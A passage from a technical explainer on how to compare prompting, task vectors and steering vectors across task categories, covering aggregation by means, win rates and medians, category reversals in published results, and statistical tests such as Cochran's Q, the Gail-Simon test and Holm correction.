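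In the LLaMA 13B comparison, weighting each category equally puts the prompt 1.7 points ahead. The weights no longer depend on how many tasks each category has, but they do depend on how the researcher defines the categories. Suppose the researcher splits the linguistic category into verb forms and other word forms, and the vector leads by the same 8.4 points in both. Linguistic tasks then make up two of six categories instead of one of five, and the prompt's lead disappears. Equal weights are reasonable if the categories are equally important, but the researcher still has to justify that assumption.

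Category averages can also hide differences between the tasks within a category. In an experiment by Dong and colleagues on the smaller LLaMA 7B, few-shot prompting scored 83% and the task vector 84% at translating English words into French. From French into English, prompting scored 82% and the task vector 70%. An average over both directions would combine a near tie with a 12-point gap.

Models can rank differently even on tasks with similar content. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and measured how similar the questions were in each pair of tasks. Similarity accounted for only about 27% of the variation in how closely the model rankings on two tasks matched. The clearest reversals occurred between similar tasks with different evaluation conventions. A category of word-pair tasks can have the same problem if some tasks accept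 synonyms and others require one exact token.

### Ranks, win rates and medians

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects to averaging scores across tasks because it treats them as if they were on one scale. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) adds that a few outlying tasks can dominate the mean. Both treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks (or metrics) vote on the models.

The simplest such method is to rank the competitors on each task and average the ranks. Another is the mean win rate, the share of competitors that a method beats on a task, averaged over tasks. *fev-bench* (2025) proves that these two always produce the same order. With M competitors and ties counted as half a win, they are related by

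$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean rank} - 1}{M - 1}$$

The 2-shot prompt wins three of the five categories and the vector wins two, which gives them win rates of 60% and 40% and mean ranks of 1.4 and 1.6. Both measures ignore the size of the gaps, so the vector's uncertain 1.1-point lead on algorithmic tasks counts as much as its 10-point deficit on knowledge. A slightly different draw of prompts could reverse the algorithmic result and make the score four to one. The win rates also show that each method won some categories, but not which ones.

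The win rate also depends on which methods are compared. If the 3-shot prompt from the same table is included, it beats the 2-shot prompt in every category but loses to the vector on linguistic tasks. The vector and the 2-shot prompt then each win three of their ten comparisons and have a mean rank of 2.4, so the 2-shot prompt loses its lead even though no score has changed. Adding another method with scores like those of the 3-shot prompt would put the vector ahead.

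*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) constructs similar examples and one about missing results. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets averages 0.6 and ranks below a model with 0.8 on each. If its developers leave out the third result, its average rises to 0.9 and it ranks first.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, changed the way it combines results across tests. HELM first used win rates because its tests had different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025, HELM Capabilities used mean scores instead, because win rates depended on which models were compared and were sensitive to small changes in scores. HELM's original reason for using win rates does not apply to word-pair suites, where every task is scored by accuracy.

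Win rates do have an advantage over means, in that a large gain on a few tasks raises a model's ranking much less. Gordienko and colleagues measured this by calculating how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top, assuming that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and leaves the other scores unchanged. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the mean and 22 under the win rate.

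Another option is to compare two methods directly and count the tasks on which each does better. Adding other methods doesn't change this count, but with three or more methods the results can form a cycle. For example, prompting may beat task vectors on most tasks, task vectors may beat function vectors on most, and function vectors may beat prompting on most. Like the win rate, this count ignores the size of the gaps.

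The median limits the influence of extreme scores, but two methods' medians can come from different task categories. Among the five category scores, the vector's median is 73.5, from translation, and the 2-shot prompt's median is 76.8, from linguistic tasks. By median, the prompt leads by 3.3 points, although the vector scores 8.4 points higher than the prompt on linguistic tasks.

A harmonic mean has the opposite effect because it gives low scores the most weight. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a benchmark that takes the harmonic mean of code-speedup scores across 498 tasks. Each task's weight is proportional to the inverse of its score, and the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the agent. The effect would be just as strong in a word-pair suite where a vector scored 80% on 33 tasks and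 1% on one. The ordinary mean would be 78%, but the harmonic mean would be only 24%.

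## Category reversals found in published comparisons, and their causes

In other published comparisons besides the LLaMA 13B table, the better method also depends on the kind of task. Such a reversal is easier to believe if something about the methods explains it, and researchers usually propose an explanation. But their task categories often differ in other ways too. Tuning one method with only one category in mind, or scoring the categories by different rules, could by itself reverse the ranking.

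### Tasks that run in both directions

To see whether bijection tasks defeat task vectors, Dong and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations, on each direction of a mapping separately and then on both together. The one-way columns below average the two directions, in percent correct:

| Task | Prompt, one way | Vector, one way | Prompt, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
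| Lowercase and uppercase | 100 | 95 | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 82.5 | 77 | 54 | 35 |
| English and Italian | 83 | 76 | 70 | 47 |
| English and Spanish | 90.5 | 81.5 | 64 | 43 |
| go and going | 99.5 | 96 | 80 | 41 |
| go and went | 98.5 | 93.5 | 52 | 33 |
| go and gone | 88 | 73.5 | 55 | 33 |
| Singular and plural | 91 | 83.5 | 76 | 51 |
| Average | 91.6 | 84.5 | 68.9 | 42.3 |

Prompting leads the vector by an average of 7 points when the task uses a mapping in one direction and 27 points when it uses both directions. The vector's two-way average is half its one-way average, as one would expect if the model could carry out either mapping but picked the direction at random. Dong and colleagues saw this on the letter task, where the model with the vector could find the right letter but not the right case. Prompting's accuracy also falls, to three quarters of its one-way level.

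These scores come without standard deviations. Noise cannot plausibly explain the 45-point gap on letter case, but it could explain gaps of a few points in a single direction.

With ten demonstrations, the prompt scores higher than the vector in every row, and its lead is larger on bijection tasks. In the LLaMA 13B comparison, the prompt had only two demonstrations, which lowered its scores on ordinary verb forms and plurals enough for the vector to overtake it there, but not on bijection tasks. The vector's weakness on bijection tasks can therefore appear as a larger deficit in one table and as a reversal in another.

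### The rank-one argument

Dong and colleagues predicted the failure from a simplified transformer. Each demonstration is a pair of vectors, x for the question and y for the answer. Earlier work had shown that one layer of linear attention answers a new query q by multiplying it by a matrix W:

$$\hat{y} = Wq, \qquad W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each demonstration adds one term to W. A single term has rank one, so its output always lies on the line through y. The query determines only how far along that line the output falls, and on which side of zero. With ten demonstrations, W can have rank up to ten, so different queries can get quite different answers.

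A task vector, they argue, is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, with weights β. In a bare prompt it acts like one blended demonstration, and W has only one term:

$$W \propto \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^\top$$

Such a matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y equals x or −x. Both outputs lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W once multiplies x by c, so applying it twice multiplies x by c². This must return x, so c² = 1 and c is 1 or −1.

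The theory therefore allows two exceptions. Copying a letter is the case y = x, and antonyms fit y = −x if the model represents "sad" as roughly the negative of "happy". The vector did well on both, scoring 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% for the prompt.

This is better evidence for the prediction than for the proof. Taken literally, the proof would also rule out turning 26 letters into 26 different capitals, because all of a rank-one matrix's outputs lie on one line. Yet the vector works on that task 91% of the time. The real model must have learned the letter pairs in training, so the vector only has to indicate which mapping to apply. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a blend of examples from both directions doesn't indicate which direction to apply. It predicts the same two exceptions, because copying a word and giving its opposite follow the same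 rule both ways.

Dong and colleagues still predict the failure in their ICLR version, where they describe the vector as a demonstration "distilled from the original ones". That wording fits either explanation.

### Precise tasks and changes of tone

In 2024, Brumley and colleagues found a reversal between two kinds of steering vector. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Function vectors beat in-context vectors on all four word tasks: antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalizing a word. In-context vectors won on both tasks that call for a change of tone, which were making toxic sentences harmless and giving a negative review a positive continuation. Some of the scores, in percent:

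| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalizing a word | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Detoxification (base Llama 2) | 67.2 ± 0.0 | 40.5 ± 33.1 | 96.2 ± 0.7 |
| Positive sentiment | 23.8 ± 2.1 | 15.4 ± 1.6 | 86.5 ± 4.1 |

The ± figures are apparently standard deviations over random seeds. The 71-point gap on sentiment is far larger than the noise. The detoxification result is less certain because the function vector's score has a spread of ±33 points and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds. The 95% interval for the 56-point gap would include zero with three seeds but not with five. The paper gives no spread for the capitalization scores, but a 31-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

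The in-context vectors in the last two rows also damaged the text. Brumley and colleagues extracted them with a format that made the output repetitive, and graded only outputs above a minimum level of word variety. For their main results on these tasks, they used another format, which gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering. A high detoxification score is also easy to get, because any text that a safety classifier doesn't flag counts as a success, even if it has little content.

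Brumley and colleagues base their explanation for the reversal on the attention heads that make up a function vector. The 20 most influential heads had a large combined effect on the country-to-capital task and a small one on detoxification. Across tasks, this effect correlated strongly with the function vector's score. They suggest that a few heads handle a precise mapping, whereas a change of tone depends on more of the network. In-context vectors come from activations throughout the model, so they can capture tone, but a single direction in those activations is unlikely to contain the exact mechanism of a word task.

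The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on only a handful of tasks. The measure may also favor word tasks, because it tracks the probability of one particular correct answer, while a polite rewording can take many forms.

On the sentiment task, in-context vectors built from different draws of examples had very different effects, even with the same number of examples and the same strength. Capitalization accuracy also varied with the format of the examples. It was 25.9% with the format from the original in-context vector method, slightly worse than no steering, and 66.5% when each right answer was paired with a random string instead. That 41-point difference is larger than the gap between the two methods.

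The tuning was also unequal. Brumley and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of examples for the in-context vectors and kept the best for each task. They did not tune the function vectors this way, because changing the strength had produced incoherent text and searching over the number of prompts took too much compute. Because the function vectors were untuned, their wins on word tasks are more convincing and their losses on tone are less so.

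They also added each function vector about a third of the way through the model, a position that Todd and colleagues chose for word tasks. Moving it to a later middle layer improved average performance on the tone tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. On word tasks, any other position lowered accuracy. Part of the reversal therefore came from using the word-task position for every task. But even if these improvements are percentage points, they are much smaller than the gaps in the table.

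### Prompting and steering in open-ended answers

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering works better than prompting, which comparisons between steering vectors can't show. It used 500 concepts at a time, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its answer. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

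For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. Prompting scored 0.89 on average. The best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.54, and difference of means 0.24. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer, scoring 0.63 against 0.70. On the 9-billion-parameter version, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63.

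The steering scores have no standard deviations, but the prompting scores allow a rough estimate of the noise. Prompting doesn't depend on a layer, so its two scores for each model differ mainly because each layer has its own sample of concepts. The two scores differ by 0.03 on the smaller model and by less than 0.01 on the larger one. Prompting's overall lead is many times larger than either difference.

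The ranking changed when the methods had to detect a concept in a text rather than produce it. The difference of means scored 0.942, a linear classifier on the activations 0.940 and prompting 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A direction that detects a concept well can still be nearly useless for producing it, since the direction from the same classifier scored only 0.10 when used for steering.

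Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced a stronger method, CCS. It starts from the difference between the mean activation for the target concept, μ_t, and the average of all the concepts' means, μ_G. It then removes the parts of this difference that probably have little to do with the concept:

$$v_t = P_t\,(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

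The filter P_t keeps only the few directions along which activations vary widely for the target concept but not for other concepts. It is meant to remove accidental features of the examples, such as a shared topic. When Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from one topic in a test on ten concepts, the unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.57 to 0.31, while CCS still scored 0.54. An unlucky draw of examples can therefore lower one steering method's score far more than another's.

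They compared CCS with prompting on AxBench concepts, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), the Big Five personality traits and basic emotions. These are the scores for Gemma-2 9B:

| Benchmark | No steering | Prompting | Difference of means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Big Five (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
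| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting beats CCS on AxBench but loses to it on the other three task suites. The same is true for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On Gemma, even the plain difference of means shows this reversal. On Qwen, the difference of means loses to prompting on personality and emotion, so the reversal there depends on the newer method, CCS. The closest result is Qwen on personality, where CCS leads by 86.3 to 85.8. With one default setting for all concepts instead of tuning for each, CCS scores 84.2, below prompting.

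Xenos and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions are particularly effective for controlling topics. That may be right, but the benchmarks also score answers differently. On AxBench, fluency and relevance count as much as the concept. On personality and emotion, the score measures only the strength of the trait, provided fluency and relevance both stay above 85 out of 100. A researcher can increase the steering strength until quality approaches that limit. The prompt was a single short instruction with no adjustable strength, and a request for a stronger emotion might have scored higher.

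The tuning also favored CCS. Xenos and colleagues tuned its settings for each concept, and for personality and emotion they picked the strength that scored highest on the evaluation prompts themselves. This could explain a half-point lead but hardly the 13-point lead on emotion. On TruthfulQA, prompting scored lower than no steering at all, which suggests a poorly worded instruction more than a limit of prompting.

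The main results include no measure of run-to-run spread. Standard errors over five draws appear only for an experiment on how many other concepts CCS needs. Human raters confirmed the judge's ranking of five methods, but the five did not include prompting.

Conversation length may also affect the comparison. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen on five AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues measured the share of replies that scored at least 1 for both concept and fluency. The share fell from 93% to 80% with CCS steering and from 91% to 71% with prompting. Prompted replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept, while steered replies kept the concept but lost some fluency. With only 30 conversations per method, the final 9-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

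### Sentiment and complexity in summaries

A study of summaries shows how much a comparison of prompting and steering can depend on steering strength and model size. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models toward a topic, a sentiment, a reading level or toxicity, and also tried prompts asking for the same properties. Their detailed comparison uses a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 250 news articles per setting.

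On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, neutral summaries averaged −0.08. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27, and a steering vector at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. Prompting had the larger effect on language complexity, raising the score from 6.0 to 7.2, while steering raised it to 6.7.

Only the sentiment half of this reversal is secure. The ± figures apparently describe the spread between articles, and Braun and colleagues report no repeated seeds. Based on those figures, the sentiment gap is about 20 standard errors and the complexity gap about 1.6. Steering's lead on sentiment also depends on steering strength. At strength 1, steering reached 0.20, less than the prompt.

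Stronger steering made the models repeat themselves and invent facts, such as positive events that were not in the article, whereas prompting hardly affected quality. A score for sentiment alone therefore favors steering, while one that also counts quality could favor prompting. The two methods were about equally effective in larger models, so the reversal found in the smallest Llama may not apply to them. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality.

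### Evidence from larger sets of tasks

With only two or six tasks per category, a different selection might not show the same pattern. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, used 3,096 tasks. They took instructions from an existing dataset and had Qwen models write at least 30 examples for each. For every task they extracted a vector from six demonstrations and a dummy query, tested it on one further example, and repeated this with ten random draws. They ran the experiment on Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

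The vector worked nearly as well as the full prompt on many single-step tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, turning a statement into a command or naming the topic of a headline. It often failed on tasks with several steps. For example, the model categorized each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark" when given the full prompt, but only repeated the list in different orders when given the vector. The gap between prompt and vector varied greatly between tasks, but this is not a reversal.

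Tikhonov and colleagues think a complex task uses several vectors, one for each step. To test this, they had the language model turn car descriptions into records with a color, a city and a model name. As it wrote each part of a new record, they replaced its hidden state with one from some position in an earlier example. In the case they show, it produced the right color only with the state from just before the earlier example's color. The state from just before the city produced the right city, but the one from before the color did not. This fits the bijection results, where one vector also seems unable to hold two operations.

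The reported scores are averages over ten sampled answers per task, with no measure of the spread between answers. With so few answers, a task's average can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points on the 10-point scale. That error is too large to rank tasks with similar scores reliably, but it cannot explain why one method solves a task and the other fails completely.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, found similar unevenness in behavioral steering. They compared four ways of computing a steering vector on eight sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as hallucination and refusal. Even under ordinary conditions, they write, success was "often driven by a subset of datasets". On Gemma-7B, for example, contrastive activation addition scored higher than a vector based on a linear classifier on hallucination (88% versus 78%) but lower on refusal (54% versus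 74%).

The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it looks. Every accuracy Ding and colleagues report for these two datasets is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions in each. If so, and if the two methods' results are treated as independent even though both answered the same questions, the hallucination gap is about 1.3 standard errors and the refusal gap about 2.1. They also used one strength per method and model for all eight datasets, so some of the unevenness may come from datasets that needed a different strength.

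The "Var" column in their tables measures variation between questions, though a reader could easily take it for variation between runs. They define it in two ways, but only one definition, the variance of the change that steering makes to the probability of the right answer, fits the zeros printed for the unsteered model. A vector with a low "Var" affects most questions similarly, but a new draw of examples could still produce a vector with a different score.

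## Telling a real category reversal from noise

In small task suites, chance alone is usually enough to make the difference between two methods change sign from one category to another. Researchers who have learned to distrust averages can overcorrect by treating every such change as meaningful.

### How often chance reverses a category

Suppose that two methods are equally good at everything, and a researcher measures the gap between them in five categories. Each measured gap is as likely to be positive as negative. All five are positive with probability (1/2)⁵, and all five are negative with the same probability, so the chance of mixed signs is

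$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 94\%$$

Mixed signs are also common when one method really is better everywhere. Say its true lead in each category equals one standard error of the measured gap. A category then reverses when noise lowers its gap by more than one standard error, which has a probability of 0.159 under a bell curve. The chance that at least one of five categories reverses is

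$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^5 \approx 58\%$$

The same calculation for other leads, and for a suite of 18 separately scored tasks, gives:

| True lead everywhere, in SEs | Mixed signs, 5 categories | Mixed signs, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 84% | over 99% |
| 1 | 58% | 96% |
| 2 | 11% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.4% |

These figures assume that the errors in different categories are independent, as they are when each category has its own queries and demonstrations.

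### Several task vectors against one

The LLaMA 13B table also contains a comparison in which the signs mean very little. Dong and colleagues tested a multi-vector variant that replaces the hidden state of every arrow in the prompt instead of only the last one. A 2-shot prompt has three arrows, so the variant uses three vectors, extracted from three separate ten-demonstration prompts. These are its gains over the single vector at two shots, in accuracy points:

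| Category | Gain | SE | Share of average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +1.10 | 1.19 | +0.13 |
| Algorithmic | +0.87 | 0.58 | +0.15 |
| Translation | −0.20 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Linguistic | −0.49 | 0.56 | −0.13 |
| Bijection | +2.05 | 1.32 | +0.54 |
| All tasks | +0.66 | 0.25 | +0.66 |

Extra vectors help with bijection tasks and hurt translation and word forms, but this is weak evidence of a reversal because both losses are smaller than one standard error. Bijection accounts for about four fifths of the average gain, and the gain on bijection is only 1.5 standard errors.

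The average gain is also less certain than the reported standard deviations suggest. If the categories vary independently, their standard deviations imply that each method's average should have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across trials. Dong and colleagues report 0.42 and 0.37, but with only five trials, values that low can easily occur by chance. Using 0.7 raises the standard error of the average gain to 0.43, which puts the gain 1.5 standard errors above zero rather than 2.6.

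Dong and colleagues write that the variant "consistently outperforms" the single vector, especially on bijection tasks. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-12B, an open model of similar size, so there are eight comparisons to check. Each cell lists the gains for one, two, three and four shots:

| Category | LLaMA 13B | Pythia-12B | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +1.80, +1.10, +0.10, +0.90 | +1.30, +1.30, +1.40, +0.50 | +1.05 |
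| Algorithmic | +1.06, +0.87, +1.20, +1.47 | −0.47, −0.53, +0.74, +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Translation | −0.54, −0.20, −0.20, +0.93 | −0.47, +1.14, −1.40, −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Linguistic | −0.40, −0.49, +0.05, −0.40 | −0.36, +0.18, +0.84, −0.31 | −0.11 |
| All tasks | +0.55, +0.66, +0.63, +0.98 | +0.09, +0.46, +0.48, +0.28 | +0.52 |
| Bijection | +1.34, +2.05, +1.60, +2.09 | +0.76, +0.57, +0.80, +0.93 | +1.27 |

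"Consistently" is a fair description of the averages, which favor the variant in all eight comparisons, and of the results for knowledge and bijection tasks. In the other three categories, the variant loses 13 of 24 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. The claim about bijection fits LLaMA better than Pythia, where knowledge tasks gained more than bijection tasks in three of the four comparisons.

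### Whether the gaps differ

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug seems to work in one group of patients and not in another. Many test each group separately and compare whether the results are significant. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* explains that a significant effect in only one group does not show that the groups differ, because the other group may have been too small for an effect to reach significance. The right method is to test directly whether the drug's effects in the two groups are equal.

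Cochran's Q, a standard tool for combining medical studies, does this. (An unrelated test for right-or-wrong answers has the same name.) It first computes a weighted mean of the category gaps, in which precise gaps count for more, and then adds up the squared distances from that mean in units of standard errors:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\sum_c \Delta_c/\text{SE}_c^2}{\sum_c 1/\text{SE}_c^2}, \qquad Q = \sum_c \frac{(\Delta_c - \bar\Delta)^2}{\text{SE}_c^2}$$

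If the true gaps are all equal, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one. Five categories give 4 degrees of freedom, so Q averages 4 and exceeds 9.5 5% of the time.

For the 0-shot task vector against the 2-shot prompt on LLaMA 13B, the weighted mean gap is +1.17. For the multi-vector variant against the single vector, it is +0.26. Each category contributes to Q as follows:

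| Category | Vector against 2-shot prompt | Several vectors against one |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 34.7 | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Translation | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Linguistic | 57.0 | 1.8 |
| Bijection | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| Q | 117 | 5.7 |

A Q of 117 would be practically impossible if the gap between the vector and the prompt were the same in every category. If extra vectors helped equally in every category, a Q of 5.7 or more would occur 22% of the time.

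Both values are approximate because the chi-square distribution assumes known standard errors, and these are estimated from only five trials per method. When a standard error is too small by chance, its category contributes too much. Welch's correction, a common adjustment for this, raises the threshold from 9.5 to about 13, which changes neither conclusion.

Another problem affects only the multi-vector comparison. Dong and colleagues appear to have tested both versions on the same prompts, so the two versions' scores are probably positively correlated, which would make the unpaired standard errors too large. If the correlation were 0.5 in every category, Q would double to 11.4, still below 13. Settling this would require the results of individual trials.

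A single comparison was too noisy to show whether the benefit of extra vectors varies by category, but combining all eight gives a more sensitive test. If their errors are independent, the mean gains in the last column of the earlier table have standard errors between 0.2 and 0.5 points, and Q is 13.6. This exceeds the corrected threshold, which is only about 10 with this much more data. The benefit therefore probably varies by category, from about a point on knowledge and bijection tasks to nothing noticeable on translation and linguistic tasks.

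These tests need a lot of data. If a suite has two equally precise categories, the difference between their gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap, so detecting a 4-point difference between categories takes as much data as detecting a 2-point overall lead.

### Whether the sign changes

A large Q does not establish a reversal. A method that leads by 2 points in one category and 12 in another can produce a very large Q without losing anywhere. Medical statisticians call a true change of sign a qualitative interaction, and *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes a separate test for it, by Gail and Simon. The test adds up the evidence on each side of zero:

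$$Q^+ = \sum_{\Delta_c>0}\frac{\Delta_c^2}{\text{SE}_c^2}, \qquad Q^- = \sum_{\Delta_c<0}\frac{\Delta_c^2}{\text{SE}_c^2}$$

A reversal is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum exceeds a threshold, which is 6.5 for five categories. Comparing the task vector with the 2-shot prompt gives sums of 78 and 43, so each method is better in at least one category. Comparing several vectors with one gives 5.5 and 0.8, which is no evidence of a reversal.

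*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that this test is not very powerful, so a negative result does not rule out a reversal. Still, it can detect a reversal that separate tests of each category miss. In an invented example by Miller, one model leads another by 2.5 points on a math benchmark (SE 0.7) but trails by 3.1 on a programming benchmark (SE 2.1) and by 2.7 on a multilingual one (SE 1.7). Only the math gap is significant by itself, but the two deficits together give a Q⁻ of 4.7, above the threshold of 4.2 for three categories. Combined, they are stronger evidence that the second model is better at something than either deficit is alone.

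### Correcting for several tests

After finding that the gaps differ, a researcher usually wants to know which categories account for the difference. When the methods are equal, testing each of five categories at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and testing each of 18 tasks gives a 60% chance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of five categories has to reach p < 0.01. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. For the task vector against the 2-shot prompt, with p-values from the t distribution:

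| Category | p | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | below 0.001 | 0.010 | vector better |
| Knowledge | below 0.001 | 0.013 | prompt better |
| Bijection | 0.008 | 0.017 | prompt better |
| Translation | 0.13 | 0.025 | undecided |
| Algorithmic | 0.27 | not reached | undecided |

In the multi-vector comparison at two shots, no category is significant even without a correction.

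Few medical researchers make such corrections. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* found that nearly half of the trials it reviewed reported results by subgroup, but less than 1% controlled the overall rate of false positives. Reviews cited in *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* suggest that researchers often turn to subgroups after finding no overall effect. A researcher whose steering vector ties with prompting on average has the same temptation to turn to task categories.

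### Pulling noisy categories toward the mean

Hierarchical models estimate all the categories together. They assume that the true gaps scatter around a common mean with some standard deviation τ, and they move each measured gap toward that mean. In the simplest version, the adjusted gap is

$$\hat\Delta_c = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_c^2}\,(\Delta_c - m)$$

where m is the common mean. A precise gap barely moves, while a noisy one moves most of the way. The researcher estimates τ from how far Q exceeds its expected value. For the multi-vector comparison at two shots, τ is about 0.5 points and m is 0.33:

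| Category | Measured gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +1.10 | +0.44 |
| Algorithmic | +0.87 | +0.56 |
| Translation | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| Linguistic | −0.49 | −0.02 |
| Bijection | +2.05 | +0.54 |

The apparent losses nearly disappear. In the comparison with the 2-shot prompt, τ is about 6.6 points and no gap changes by more than 0.7 points, so the vector still leads by 8.2 points on linguistic tasks and trails by 9.3 points on knowledge tasks.

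The adjustment for bijection is probably too strong. The model treats the five categories as interchangeable, but Dong and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a larger gain on bijection, and the gain averages 1.27 over all eight comparisons. With only five categories, τ is also very uncertain.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend fuller versions of such models for AI evaluations. They argue that analyzing each domain separately leads to exaggerated claims about where one model beats another, and that a joint model makes a correction for multiple tests unnecessary. Pulling the estimates together does guard against chance extremes, but the strength of this protection depends on the assumed distribution of τ. In their example comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the joint model gave much the same differences as separate tests, because most of the benchmarks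 had at least 1,000 questions.

They call two models equivalent when the uncertainty interval for one model's score lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small suites, where the intervals are wide and one can easily contain the other even though the models differ. It is better to compute an interval for the difference between the scores and check whether it excludes every gap large enough to matter.

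Pooling helps most when some tasks have far fewer questions than others. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of them very small, in which an ordinary bootstrap interval misses a real difference between two models. Researchers can also decide whether to pool by testing whether a pooled model predicts held-out results better than separate ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, made this comparison on five tasks and chose the pooled model because it predicted better.

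### New queries and new tasks

All the standard errors so far estimate how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new prompts for the same tasks. But a claim about "knowledge tasks" covers more than the four in the suite (capitals, native languages, continents and religions).

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second.

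The same applies one level up, to tasks. If the true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of σ_task, the variance of a category gap based on T tasks is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new tasks}}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{new queries}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T}$$

More queries shrink only the first term, query noise. A researcher can divide the standard deviation of the measured task gaps by √T, which includes both terms because each measured gap already contains query noise.

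Dong and colleagues publish task-level scores for translation on LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations, but not for LLaMA 13B. The vector scores 1 point above the prompt from English into French, 6 below into Italian and 4 below into Spanish. From those languages into English, it scores 12, 8 and 14 points below the prompt, respectively. The six gaps have a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

If the gaps on the four knowledge tasks varied as much on LLaMA 13B, the 95% interval for the vector's 10-point deficit on new tasks would run from about −19 to −1. The interval for new queries on the same four tasks runs from −14 to −6. The interval for new tasks is about twice as wide, partly because a standard deviation estimated from four tasks has only 3 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 3.18.

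Using the same 5.5-point spread in every category lowers Q for the comparison between the vector and the 2-shot prompt from 117 to about 45. Halving the number of tasks, because some use the same word pairs in opposite directions, would still leave Q at about 23. The differences between categories would therefore probably appear with other tasks of the same kinds, although these tasks are not a random sample from a larger set.

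### Categories chosen after the results

None of these tests protects against a researcher defining the categories after seeing the scores. With 34 tasks, anyone can put the vector's best tasks in one group and its worst in another, and Cochran's Q will show a large difference between the groups.

Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, warns doctors against choosing treatments by subgroup results. A well-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. In the first five weeks, 804 patients on aspirin died, compared with 1,016 on placebo. But among patients born under Libra or Gemini, aspirin seemed useless, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo. Aspirin's effect in these patients differed from its effect in the rest by roughly 2.5 standard errors, so even the correct test for a difference between groups would be significant. But twelve star signs form 66 pairs,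 so at least one pair was likely to look this unusual by chance.

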